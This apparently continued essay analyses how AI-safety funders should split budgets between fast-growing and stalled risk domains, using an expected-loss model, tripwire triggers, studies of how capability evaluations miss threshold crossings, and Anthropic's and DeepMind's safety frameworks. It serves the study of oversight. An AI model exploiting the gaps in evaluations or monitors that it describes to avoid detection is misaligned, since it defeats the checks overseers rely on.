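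Even eight months may be optimistic for a core team, which would already have staff, access and some tests, because a new laboratory trial alone took that long from first session to paper. The team would have to act on early results or rely on tests it had already checked against laboratory work.

### Borrowing people and tools from other domains

Someone who favors following growth can reply that these calculations exaggerate the lead time, because much of the work is the same in every domain. Engineers who can run an AI agent safely on a hacking task can also run one on a biology task. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to build on it. AISI also adopted METR's method for measuring time horizons in software and applied it to cyber. It ran its first tests in several domains within a year of its founding.

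Bryce Cai of SecureBio, the biosecurity group, noted that progress on tests in other fields seems to match progress in biology (Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*). If so, people who work on other risks could give early warning about biology. But Cai was describing test scores, which did not predict the result of the laboratory trial.

Specialist knowledge transfers much less. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that outside evaluators with specialised knowledge can think of new ways to probe a model. Even AISI, which had tested hacking skills for more than two years, used outside specialists to build and check Zero Energy. A cyber engineer could run AISI's photograph questions on a new model in an afternoon but could not have written them or judged whether the expert answers were right. Similarly, a monitor built to block questions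 about biological viruses will not stop a cyberattack.

Suppose that, in the illustrative example, borrowed engineers and tools cut the time for hiring and first tests from ten months to four. The lead time would then fall from 24 months to 18, which is still longer than the 12 months between revival and danger.

How easily expertise transfers between domains also affects what a funder gives up by spreading effort. If it transfers easily, each engineer who works on a stalled risk is one fewer for cyber, but the funder can also move that engineer back quickly. If it doesn't, a virologist would be of little use to the cyber team and hard to replace, so the funder saves only the salary by letting the virologist go. The sensible compromise is to keep the specialists in the stalled domain and lend most of the engineers to the fast-growing one.

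### Expertise that goes out of date

A standing team's work may also lose its value before anyone needs it. Cai reported that models had nearly saturated many biology tests within two years. LAB-Bench came out of Open Philanthropy's 2023 call, and by early 2025 a model had matched or beaten people in two of its five categories. In cyber, Infosecurity Magazine reported that AISI tested a model on a small, weakly defended network in April 2026, then built a series of harder networks. By December, models had beaten the hardest. Even the laboratory trial became dated while it was running, because participants got access to GPT-5 only in the seventh week and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last.

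This is a good argument against building a large stock of tests for a danger that may be years away, but a weaker one against keeping specialists. Knowledge about people and laboratories lasts longer than knowledge about any one model. The finding that about 7% of novices completed the virus-related tasks without AI will help researchers design the next trial, whichever model they use. Expert scores on a set of laboratory photographs and a list of the steps at which novices fail will help too.

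Tests also become outdated as models improve, so they last longest in domains where models improve slowest. Replacing them costs the most in the fastest-growing domain, where a test may last only a few months. A funder who follows growth will pay for replacements repeatedly. That may be necessary, but it is little reason to think specialists in slower domains are a waste.

An institute can also lose expertise it has already built. A biologist who spends five years monitoring a capability that isn't improving may lose touch with laboratory work or leave out of boredom. The institute can reduce that risk by giving its specialists useful work in the meantime, such as running trials, advising companies on what to remove from training data, or helping the government improve checks on DNA orders.

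### AI that does the research

The newest reply is that AI can do much of a safety team's work, so a funder could build expertise quickly when needed. Companies already use AI heavily in their own research. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's letter says that Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day, up from half a workday at the start of the year. Many of these figures are the companies' own estimates.

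AI should shorten some steps in biology as well. AISI found that models write laboratory protocols in seconds that would take an expert several hours, and that AI help might cut the time needed to design a plasmid from weeks to days. A new team could use such tools to draft test questions, analyse a trial's data or search for attacks on safeguards.

Other steps are hard to automate. Having a computer analyse the results doesn't help novices learn to grow cells faster, and the government determines how long a security clearance takes. Someone also has to judge whether the AI's work is good. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for its November assessment useful. AISI warns in its letter that if AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking, and their mistakes could carry over into the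 next generation of models. A funder with no biologists would struggle to recognise a poor biology test written by an AI system.

Even so, the time saved could be large. In the same illustrative example, suppose that AI cuts the wait between the end of the trial and its results from six months to one, and the work on safeguards from six months to three. With the six months saved by borrowing engineers, a new team's lead time falls from 24 months to ten. The team would then be ready two months before the danger, even if the funder had never paid for a core team. If every part of this worked, a funder could wait for the revival before funding a team, as long as somebody noticed the revival within two months.

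But AI speeds up work on the dangerous capability as well as work on safety. If automated research also halved the time between revival and danger, from 12 months to six, the new team would again be four months late. The core team could use the same tools and would already have specialists to check the results. AISI also writes in its letter that automation may progress more slowly than expected, since computing power and training data are limited and models still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. A funder who lets the specialists go now is betting that AI will be able to replace them by the time the capability revives and that it won't have made the danger arrive sooner.

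## Dividing a budget when trends may reverse

Keeping a core team on a stalled capability shortens the lead time if the capability starts improving again, but the team's salaries could instead pay for more work on cyber. Whether the team is worth funding depends on how likely each danger is and how much one more researcher adds to a domain that already has many. We can compare the two policies with a simple model of our own, using illustrative numbers.

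### Two domains and one budget

Suppose a funder wants to minimise expected loss. For each risk domain, this is the harm the danger would do multiplied by its chance of happening, and the funder adds up the results:

expected loss = sum over domains of p × S × exp(−x / k)

Here p is the chance that the danger arrives within the funder's planning period, S is the harm it would do if nobody had prepared, and x is the spending on that domain. The term exp(−x/k) is the share of the harm that would still occur, and the constant k sets how fast returns diminish. If k is 40, every 28 units of spending halve the remaining harm, so the first 28 units remove half of S and the next 28 remove a quarter.

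A capability's growth rate matters only through p, which also depends on how close the capability already is to its danger threshold.

In one example, two domains share a budget of 100 units, and both have a severity of 1 and a k of 40. The danger has a 0.6 chance of arriving in the fast domain and a 0.2 chance in the stalled one. With no spending, the expected loss would be 0.8.

| Spending on fast and stalled domains | Loss from fast domain | Loss from stalled domain | Total expected loss |
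|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 0.049 | 0.200 | 0.249 |
| 72 and 28 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.198 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.172 | 0.057 | 0.229 |

Following growth does worst of the three, and four fifths of its loss comes from the domain it neglects. The 72 to 28 split is the best possible. At that point one more unit would do equal good in either domain, which happens when:

x₁ − x₂ = k × ln(p₁ / p₂)

With these numbers the gap is 44, so the first 44 units go to the fast domain and the funder divides the other 56 equally. Putting everything into the fast domain is best only if the gap is as large as the whole budget, which requires the fast domain's p to be more than about 12 times the other's. If the harms differ in size, the same rule applies to p × S.

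The funder in this model cares only about the average outcome. It still spreads its money, because the hundredth unit spent on the fast domain removes only a quarter as much loss as the first unit spent on the stalled one. Diminishing returns therefore justify spreading even for a funder that doesn't want insurance, though people often defend spreading as insurance.

### How likely a revival has to be

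The 0.2 for the stalled domain comes roughly from the earlier example, in which a stalled capability had a 15% chance of reviving each year, or 39% over three years. If half of all revivals led to real danger within the period, p would be about 0.2. The table also shows p for the other two rates in that example, 5% and 50%, under the same assumption.

| Yearly chance of revival | p in stalled domain | Loss if all on fast domain | Loss with equal split | Best split | Loss with best split |
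|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.119 | 0.192 | 93 and 7 | 0.117 |
| 15% | 0.20 | 0.249 | 0.229 | 72 and 28 | 0.198 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.489 | 0.298 | 56 and 44 | 0.294 |

If the chance of a reversal is 5%, following growth is nearly the best choice, since the best split reduces the loss by only 0.002, while dividing the money equally would be a serious mistake. At 50%, following growth leaves a far larger loss than an equal split.

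A funder who can't choose among the three rows can average their values of p, because the loss is proportional to p. The average is about 0.24, which gives a best split of 69 to 31. Not knowing the chance of revival is therefore no reason to treat it as zero.

A common rule of thumb is to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the survey of 272 experts, notes that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises this. In the middle row, the rule gives a split of 75 to 25, with a loss of 0.199. It comes within four units of the best split in all three rows, but this is partly luck, because the best split depends heavily on the size of the budget, which the rule ignores.

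### Whether 100 is a large budget

Whether a budget is large depends on k. If k were 20, the fast domain should get the whole budget only if its p were at least about 148 times the other's. If k were above 91, the fast domain should get everything even in the original example, because 100 units would not lower returns there enough to justify spending elsewhere. An advocate of following growth could accept the model and believe that k is high, meaning that each extra researcher in cyber safety still achieves nearly as much as the last.

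There is little evidence on this. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the same kind of curve in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* to model one danger, the loss of human control over AI. A company's safety research builds up knowledge, and each fixed addition to that knowledge halves the monthly chance of catastrophe. Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a cap on that chance and a limit on how long AI development is delayed. In the paper's scenario, the most advanced model's risk would be about 57 times the cap without protection, so research would have to halve it almost six times. If safety research were less than about three fifths as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits. Gan adds that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research prevents, and the scenario rests on the judgements of the AI Futures Project,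 a forecasting group.

The budget to consider is also the whole field's, because returns depend on what others have already funded. Suppose governments and companies had already put 80 units into cyber and 5 into biology, with p still at 0.6 for cyber and 0.2 for biology. A foundation with 15 units to add should give them all to biology, where the next unit would remove about twice as much loss. If governments and companies had put only 30 units into cyber and none into biology, a foundation with 10 units should give them all to cyber. So a foundation could be right to follow growth one year and wrong the next, even if the capabilities hadn't changed.

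Returns may also differ between domains, and safeguard work probably achieves less in cyber than in biology. Suppose that k is 80 in the fast domain and 40 in the stalled one, so that the fast domain needs twice as much spending for the same protection. The best split becomes 77 to 23, slightly more in favour of the fast domain. Each unit of spending achieves less on a harder problem, but there is also more harm left to remove, and with this budget the second effect is larger. With a budget of 40, the fast domain would get a little less than before.

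### When half a team achieves nothing

The formula assumes that even one unit of spending does some good, but real programmes often need a minimum size. Paying for only a quarter of the participants a laboratory trial needs may produce no useful findings, and one virologist with no laboratory, engineers or access to unreleased models can do little more than write memos.

If the stalled domain needs at least 60 units to achieve anything, the 28 units it gets under the 72 to 28 split provide no protection. Giving it 60 units means a 40 to 60 split, which has a loss of 0.265, worse than the 0.249 from following growth. The two policies have equal losses when the minimum is 56 units. For an institute with forty researchers, a second team is well worth having if it can work with eleven people, but not if it needs more than about twenty-two.

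Spreading therefore fails if the smallest useful team is large compared with the budget. That minimum varies by domain. Paying participants in Hackenburg's third round of persuasion experiments cost about £50,000, so even a small funder could keep that work going. But O'Brien and colleagues' experts thought $10 million would barely advance some areas, two of which matter for loss of control. A funder with $10 million to spend on all four domains should probably leave those areas to a larger one.

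Economists have studied a similar problem in research and development. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the RAND Corporation, concluded that the US Air Force had the clearest case for paying for several competing designs at once when it wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated dart throws and found that when a few attempts are worth far more than the rest, the best number of attempts falls as each one becomes more expensive.

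The Air Force needed only one design to succeed, but good protection against cyberattacks doesn't make up for a failure to prevent a pandemic. AI safety funders therefore have more reason to cover several domains than the Air Force had to fund several aircraft, though the point about cost still applies. Nelson's reasoning applies more directly within a domain, for instance to a choice between three untested ways of monitoring biology questions.

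Separate organisations can also solve the problem of minimum size by specialising. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world affects the whole community's portfolio of work even more than it affects what each person should do. If a useful team needs 60 units, two institutes can cover both domains when one takes cyber and the other takes biology, but would waste part of their money if each split its budget. They need to tell each other their plans, because otherwise both may read the same charts and choose cyber.

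### When both dangers come together

Dangers in different domains may have a common cause, such as automated AI research that speeds up both hacking and biology. Such a link might seem to weaken the case for spreading effort, just as investors gain less from diversifying when their shares tend to fall together.

In the model, the link between the domains doesn't affect expected loss, because the funder adds up their losses whether or not they arrive together. It does affect the chances of having both disasters or at least one. The 0.099 left in each domain under the best split can be treated as a 9.9% chance of disaster. If the two disasters are independent, the chance of both is about 1% and the chance of at least one is about 19%. If they always come together, each of these chances is 9.9%. The average number of disasters is 0.198 in either case.

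Some funders will care whether the two disasters coincide, but this gives no extra reason to spread the budget. A country that suffers a pandemic while its hospitals' computers are down may be much worse off than one that suffers the two disasters ten years apart. If the funder follows growth, however, a cyber disaster has a 4.9% chance and a biological one 20%, so the chance of both is at most 4.9%. Anyone who fears the double disaster above all should focus on preventing at least one of the two, which favours concentration.

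The case for general safeguards is stronger when risks share a cause. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that one model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, so a measure applied to the model itself, such as protecting it from theft, can reduce several risks. In our example, general work would beat the best split of specialist work if it were at least 56% as effective as specialist work in each domain. Monitors and refusal training have mostly fallen below that threshold, but theft prevention may reach it.

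### What closing a team destroys

So far the funder has had to divide the whole budget at once. A real funder spends it over several years and sees new test results during that time, so decisions that keep later choices open have extra value.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. If people expect to learn more about the land's value, they have an extra reason to wait, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists call the value of waiting in such cases quasi-option value. According to the OECD, which advises governments on policy, it exists only if the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance of learning more.

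Closing a biology team meets the first and last conditions, since trends are uncertain and every new model brings new results. Whether the closure is irreversible depends on how long rebuilding would take, because the funder could hire again but perhaps not before the danger arrives.

The same model can give a rough estimate of this. Suppose the funder spends 50 units, learns whether the danger in the stalled domain, biology, is coming, and then spends the other 50. In the first half, 10 units go to a core biology team and 40 to cyber. If biology stays stalled, which has an 80% chance, cyber gets the remaining 50. If biology revives, it gets the remaining 50 instead, for a total of 60.

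| Outcome | Chance | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revival | 80% | 0.6 × exp(−90/40) | 0.063 |
| Revival | 20% | 0.6 × exp(−40/40) + exp(−60/40) | 0.444 |

The average loss is 0.139, compared with 0.198 for the best fixed split. The objection about minimum size does not apply to this plan either, because the revived domain gets the 60 units it would need, and only when there is a threat to defend against.

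A funder who closes the core team instead has an expected loss of 0.249 if new biologists would arrive too late to help, and 0.131 if they could start at once and work just as well. Keeping the team lowers the expected loss by about 0.11 in the first case and raises it by about 0.008 in the second, so it is the better choice unless the funder is almost certain that it could rebuild the team in time.

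The calculation favors the core team by assuming that the funder learns of the revival with certainty while half the money is left. For that to happen, someone would need to have agreed in advance on triggers for moving the money.

Irreversibility is also a reason to be careful about what the core team buys. The OECD notes that investments can be irreversible too, if the equipment has one use and can't be converted to another, and mentions fishing fleets as the usual example. A specialised laboratory for a danger that never arrives is the same kind of investment. Keeping options open is therefore a reason to fund people, data and general-purpose tools in a stalled domain, and to avoid expensive facilities there until the danger is clearer.

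### The cost of changing course

A funder who moves everyone out of a domain will also learn less about whether it is reviving. Mathematicians study a similar problem, called the bandit problem after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover that another is better.

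If switching machines costs money, a sensible gambler stays with the current one until another looks clearly better. Suppose a funder has divided its 100 units equally and wants to reach the 72 to 28 split, but specialists who change domain keep only half of their usefulness. Moving 22 units adds only 11 effective units to the fast domain, and the loss becomes 0.230, slightly worse than the 0.229 from moving none. The best choice is to move about 11 units, which lowers the loss to 0.225. No move would help if the fast domain's p were less than twice the other's.

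Growth rates change too often to justify moving staff after every revision like the one AISI made to its cyber estimate. Each move would bring the same losses, and some would only undo the previous move. New money and new recruits have no old domain to leave, so a funder can steer them towards the fast-growing domain without those losses.

### Spending early or late

A funder who has chosen which domains to support must still decide when to spend. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that people working to reduce existential risk should, all else being equal, work early and on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when each risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join in later.

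This argument seems to favor cyber, where danger is nearest, but it also applies to dangers that are unlikely to come soon and would leave no time to prepare if they did. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* argues that society may be investing too little in the possibility that powerful AI arrives soon, even though that is relatively unlikely, because there would be no later chance to work on it. The same reasoning applies to a sudden revival in biology. If many newcomers are about to enter cyber, an early funder also adds more by funding areas they won't enter.

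Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project gives reasons both to wait and to start early. Waiting can make sense because people see distant dangers poorly, so early work on them may turn out to be misguided. Cyber specialists know what they have to defend against, while biologists preparing for a model that doesn't exist may prepare for the wrong one. But some work is more valuable when done early. Ord's examples include setting a field's direction, improving one's own skills, increasing the number of people who can help, and starting tasks that must be done in sequence, which extra people can't speed up. The best early work in a stalled domain is therefore training people and learning how to run a trial. Specific safeguards can follow once there is a specific threat.

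*Timing of existential risk mitigation* adds that one risk may need different work depending on when it strikes. If climate change does great damage in the next decade, for example, the cause is likely to be an unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming. By the same reasoning, if a stalled biological capability becomes dangerous within two years, the cause will probably be an abrupt change, such as a new training method or a better scaffold. A core team should look for such changes.

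The case for starting early is stronger within a single danger. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers how an AI company should divide its computing power among customers, building more capable models and safety research. In its analysis, safety research that uses computing power diverted from customers should come early relative to customers' own use, because knowledge gained early protects against every stronger model that follows. In one scenario, customers give up 11.5% of their services over the period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results depend on assumed risks and cover only loss of control, so they can't show how to divide money between that domain and biology.

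Gan's paper raises the question of whether the total budget has to stay fixed, which the debate between following growth and spreading effort can obscure. In our model, raising the budget from 100 to 150 would cut the loss under the best split from 0.198 to 0.106, a bigger gain than any reallocation of the original budget. If funding followed growth, the same increase would cut the loss only from 0.249 to 0.214, because the extra money would go where returns had already diminished. A funder who expects safety budgets to grow quickly therefore has more reason to start funding a second domain now.

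Holding money back for a revival differs from mission hedging, which means owning assets, such as shares in AI companies, that gain value when the problem gets worse.

### Whether any domain is safe to drop

The model needs real estimates of p. The closest available source is the survey of 272 experts, run by the research group MIT FutureTech with the University of Queensland. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They answered in three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. Because the catastrophic level is meant to be about equally bad for every risk, the percentages experts gave it can stand in for p × S.

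If companies and governments did nothing new, the experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The margins of error, roughly 15% to 28% for the first and 17% to 26% for the second, are too wide to show which risk is higher. They put misaligned AI, the category closest to loss of control, at about 17%. Every risk on the list was above 5% even if governments and companies made sensible efforts, so the highest figure is at most about four times the lowest, below the ratio of 12 needed to justify putting everything into one domain.

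A much smaller difference in risk can justify leaving out a single domain. When three domains split 100 units equally, each gets about 33, and additional money still achieves a good deal at that level. If each of the three had a 21% chance of catastrophe, a fourth domain should get nothing unless its own chance was above about 9%. Eighteen of the 24 risks were at 10% or more, which is above that threshold, though only slightly for the lowest of them. With a budget of 200, the threshold falls to about 4%, and every risk on the list should get some funding.

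The survey also gives weak evidence on whether 100 units with a k of 40 is realistic. The experts thought that sensible efforts would cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. In the formula, that means spending a little over half of k on the domain. The same effort in four domains would take about 2.2 times k, close to the 2.5 assumed here. But each expert imagined a different set of measures, and according to the paper, risks with high starting figures had more room to fall.

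The experts surveyed were not trained forecasters, and the paper acknowledges that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher chances than skilled forecasters do. If they exaggerated every risk by the same factor, the best split would not change, because it depends only on the ratios between the risks. A bigger problem is that the experts rated only the risks in their own fields. If specialists in each field overrate their own danger, the estimates will be closer together than the real dangers are, which makes spreading the budget look better than it is.

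One question avoids this difficulty because every expert could choose from all 24 risks. When asked which three concerned them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 22.1% chose disinformation and influence, the category closest to persuasion. The gap is small, but the answers measure concern rather than probability, and experts may pick a risk because it has been in the news.

The experts also weren't asked how easy each risk would be to reduce, so the survey can't supply a separate k for each domain. The categories overlap too, since an AI system that helped somebody make a pathogen could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) says readers shouldn't combine the percentages into one figure, partly for this reason. The model can add up dangers that tend to arrive together, but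 it would count a pathogen that falls under two categories twice.

Cyber capability has grown a great deal since the experts answered, and they might now give a cyber catastrophe a higher chance. But even if one were certain, on these assumptions cyber risk would deserve the whole budget only if every other domain's chance of an equally bad catastrophe were below about 8%.

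## Watching every domain and spending when a trigger is met

In the earlier example, holding back half the budget helped because the funder learned of the revival before spending the money. A *trigger* makes that more likely. It is a measured result, agreed in advance, that releases more money, people or safeguards for a risk domain. A funder using triggers runs cheap tests in every domain and saves heavy spending for domains where a trigger is met.

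AI companies adopted a version of this first. In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this sort, with little explanation of how they had chosen their thresholds. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply the reasoning. He calls an ability that triggers such a response a *tripwire*.

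### Building a trigger

The work starts with choosing something to measure. Karnofsky proposes six tripwires, which fall into the same four risk domains.

| Risk domain | Ability that would set off the response |
|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | Advising a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon |
| Chemistry and biology | Helping several states with moderate resources match what a well-funded team of top experts could do in 2023 |
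| Cyber | Raising a state with moderate resources to the technical level of the best intelligence services |
| Cyber | Finding serious new software vulnerabilities dramatically faster |
| Persuasion | Changing dramatically more minds or votes for each dollar that a professional campaign spends |
| Loss of control | Doing the work of a top AI company's research teams at a similar cost |

He pairs tripwires with *limit evals*, the hardest tests that are practical to run. In biology, novices might attempt harmless laboratory work as difficult as making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. In persuasion, professionals would build the best AI campaign they could, and a trial would compare its cost per changed vote with that of advertising or canvassing. Evaluators can't run limit evals on every model, so they also write cheap tests of skills that a model would need to pass them.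 A model that fails a cheap test is unlikely to pass the limit eval, so watching a domain costs little while models keep failing its cheap tests.

The funder must then decide what result counts as the trigger. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for abilities that might appear fairly soon, have a believable path to harm, and need safeguards that take a lot of preparation. He also looks for a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify, he says, because banks could improve their defences after the first incidents, before the losses became very large. By the same standard, he finds the case for cyber weaker than for some other risks, although cyber capability has since grown fastest.

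A tripwire marks the point at which serious harm becomes possible, and a funder has to act earlier than that, by at least the lead time. The gap between tests matters too, because a model can pass the trigger the day after a test and nobody will know until the next one. If D is the danger level, L the lead time, m the time between tests and d the doubling time, the trigger should be no higher than:

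trigger level = D / 2^((L + m) / d)

In the earlier cyber example, a team that needs eight months to prepare could wait until models managed 12-hour tasks only if it tested them constantly. With a test every three months, the trigger would have to drop to about 8 hours, and with a test every six months, to about 5.

Like the earlier rule for when to start, the formula fails for a stalled capability because it sets the trigger at the danger level itself. The funder has to assume how fast the capability might grow if progress resumed. In practice, that means treating any clear improvement on today's best score as a reason to look more closely.

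AI companies and funders also need to decide in advance how they will respond. For an AI company, Karnofsky has in mind safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help, security strong enough to prevent theft of the model, and a way to detect or counter a model that works against its developers. A funder's response is simpler but should be just as specific. For example, an agreement that a certain test result sends a stated sum to the biology team and moves two cyber engineers there for six months is hard to evade, unlike a promise to take biology seriously.

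The last part is a schedule for retesting. Evaluators also need to retest when a new scaffold appears or when an attacker can afford more tokens, since either can raise a score without a new model.

### When the tests miss the crossing

A trigger is only as good as the tests behind it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testers can fail to notice that a capability has passed a threshold. They place danger on a single scale, and each level of danger has a detection rate, which is higher where testers have worked harder. The testers' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. The chance that they never notice a crossing is:

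chance of missing = exp(−total detection rate above the threshold)

The total is the sum of the detection rates at every level between the threshold and the model's true ability. In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. A programme that tests thinly and equally at every level misses the crossing a little under 10% of the time. If its testing nearly stops at level 6, it misses 40% of the time. Even then, a programme with four times the detection rate misses only about 10% of the time. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing stops, both programmes miss it more than 80% of the time. Evaluators therefore need tests well above the trigger, at levels no current model can reach, so that they have further chances to notice a model that slipped past it.

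Bova and colleagues also simulated what happens when competition makes companies cut their spending on new tests. Estimates stayed accurate for a while because the early money had paid for tests somewhat ahead of the models. Once models passed the last well-funded test, the estimates fell far behind with little warning. The same could happen to a funder who built good biology tests and then stopped. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near today's best models and tests of more severe dangers, since estimates fall steadily behind if all the money goes to the first kind, and nobody tracks the trend towards severe dangers if it all goes to the second.

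The model's numbers are invented, and it has no false alarms. Bova and colleagues say it is hard to work out a real test's detection rate, so their results show how watching can fail but not how often.

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, used real data on the cost of testing. He took METR's time horizons, assumed they would keep doubling about every seven months until 2030, and found that a task twice as long typically costs a model about twice as much to attempt. He defined a full test as one that covers the range from tasks the model solves 90% of the time to tasks it solves 10% of the time. When money is short, the evaluators in his simulation drop the longest tasks first.

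Suppose a full test covers tasks from 1 to 16 hours long. Because the long tasks cost so much, half the budget pays for tasks up to about 8.5 hours, and a tenth pays only for tasks up to about 2.5 hours.

Bova then compared two ways of reading the results, with the threshold at tasks that would take a person about 290 hours. The first, which he sees as close to normal practice, was a score that gives harder tasks more weight. It detected the crossing on time only with nearly the full budget. As the budget shrank, detection came late, and the crossing was increasingly likely to go undetected through 2030. The second was METR's curve, which uses each task's length to estimate the horizon. It detected the crossing on time even with large budget cuts.

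This is a good reason to record how hard every task is, which costs little. But Bova's simulated models follow the same kind of curve that METR's method fits, which gave the method an advantage. It could still miss a real model that does better on long tasks than its results on short ones suggest. Bova's cost estimates also imply that the price of a full test doubles whenever the horizon does. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, a full cyber test would cost nearly six times as much after a year, unless computation became cheaper. The cost would hardly change in a stalled domain, so watching stays cheapest in the domains that someone following growth would drop.

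A full budget doesn't help if testers fail to draw out what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Tests in one domain weren't designed to provide the sixfold safety margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be low. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. Avoiding rushed work is a fair reason for the change, but a capability that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six.

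### When the tests can't settle it

Anthropic's policy has the longest record of any such commitment. In the first version, dated September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

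Anthropic (2026) gave fuller reasons when it published the rewrite. The thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. The next level of safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report, which concluded that protecting models from the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

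In place of the old promise, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outsiders must review the report in some circumstances. An April 2026 update clarified that the company may still choose to pause. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

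The record of such triggers is mixed. Anthropic's trigger for biology led to heavy spending. In May 2025 the company activated its stricter safeguards, which include software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content, although it could not prove that the models had crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. However, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop. Stopping would have cost it far more than the safeguards did and would have benefited its competitors.

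A funder's trigger should be easier to keep because it only has to move money, and it doesn't need proof either. The model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much evidence is enough. In it, the funder has spent 40 units on cyber and 10 on biology and must decide where to put the other 50. If it moves them to biology and no danger comes, the expected loss is 0.221 instead of 0.063. If it leaves them in cyber and the biological danger does come, the expected loss is 0.842 instead of 0.444. The second mistake adds about two and a half times as much expected loss as the first, so on these numbers the funder should move the money once the chance of danger in biology exceeds about 28%. Tests like Anthropic's, which can't show whether the risk is low or high, might well be enough to justify moving it.

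The harder problem is that whoever sets a trigger can also change it. In the month that Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the security part of the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, saying this would track the danger better. A threshold may need correcting as people learn more, but outsiders who read a log of changes can't easily tell a correction from a retreat. Bova and colleagues also warn of motivated reasoning, in which people working to a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false alarms and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. Funders have deadlines too, and a cyber team about to lose its next grant has a reason to find faults in the biology test. Both problems would be smaller if someone outside had to approve any change. Anthropic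 has moved a little in this direction. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

### DeepMind's case for waiting

Google DeepMind's safety plan goes further and defers some risks altogether. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can wait for a catastrophe before preparing for it, but that early preparation has little evidence to go on and may prove useless or harmful. They therefore prepare for risks from capabilities they can foresee and defer the others, because safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise. They defer the risk that a model's goals drift as it reasons its way to new concepts, the risk from AI systems that edit their own parameters, and any new dangers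 from superintelligence.

This doesn't justify abandoning stalled domains. Under DeepMind's rule, the reason to defer a risk is that nobody can see how the capability would arise. People can already see several ways progress in biology could resume, including better training rubrics and coding agents that rebuild biological tools. On that reading, biology is a risk to prepare for even if its scores are flat.

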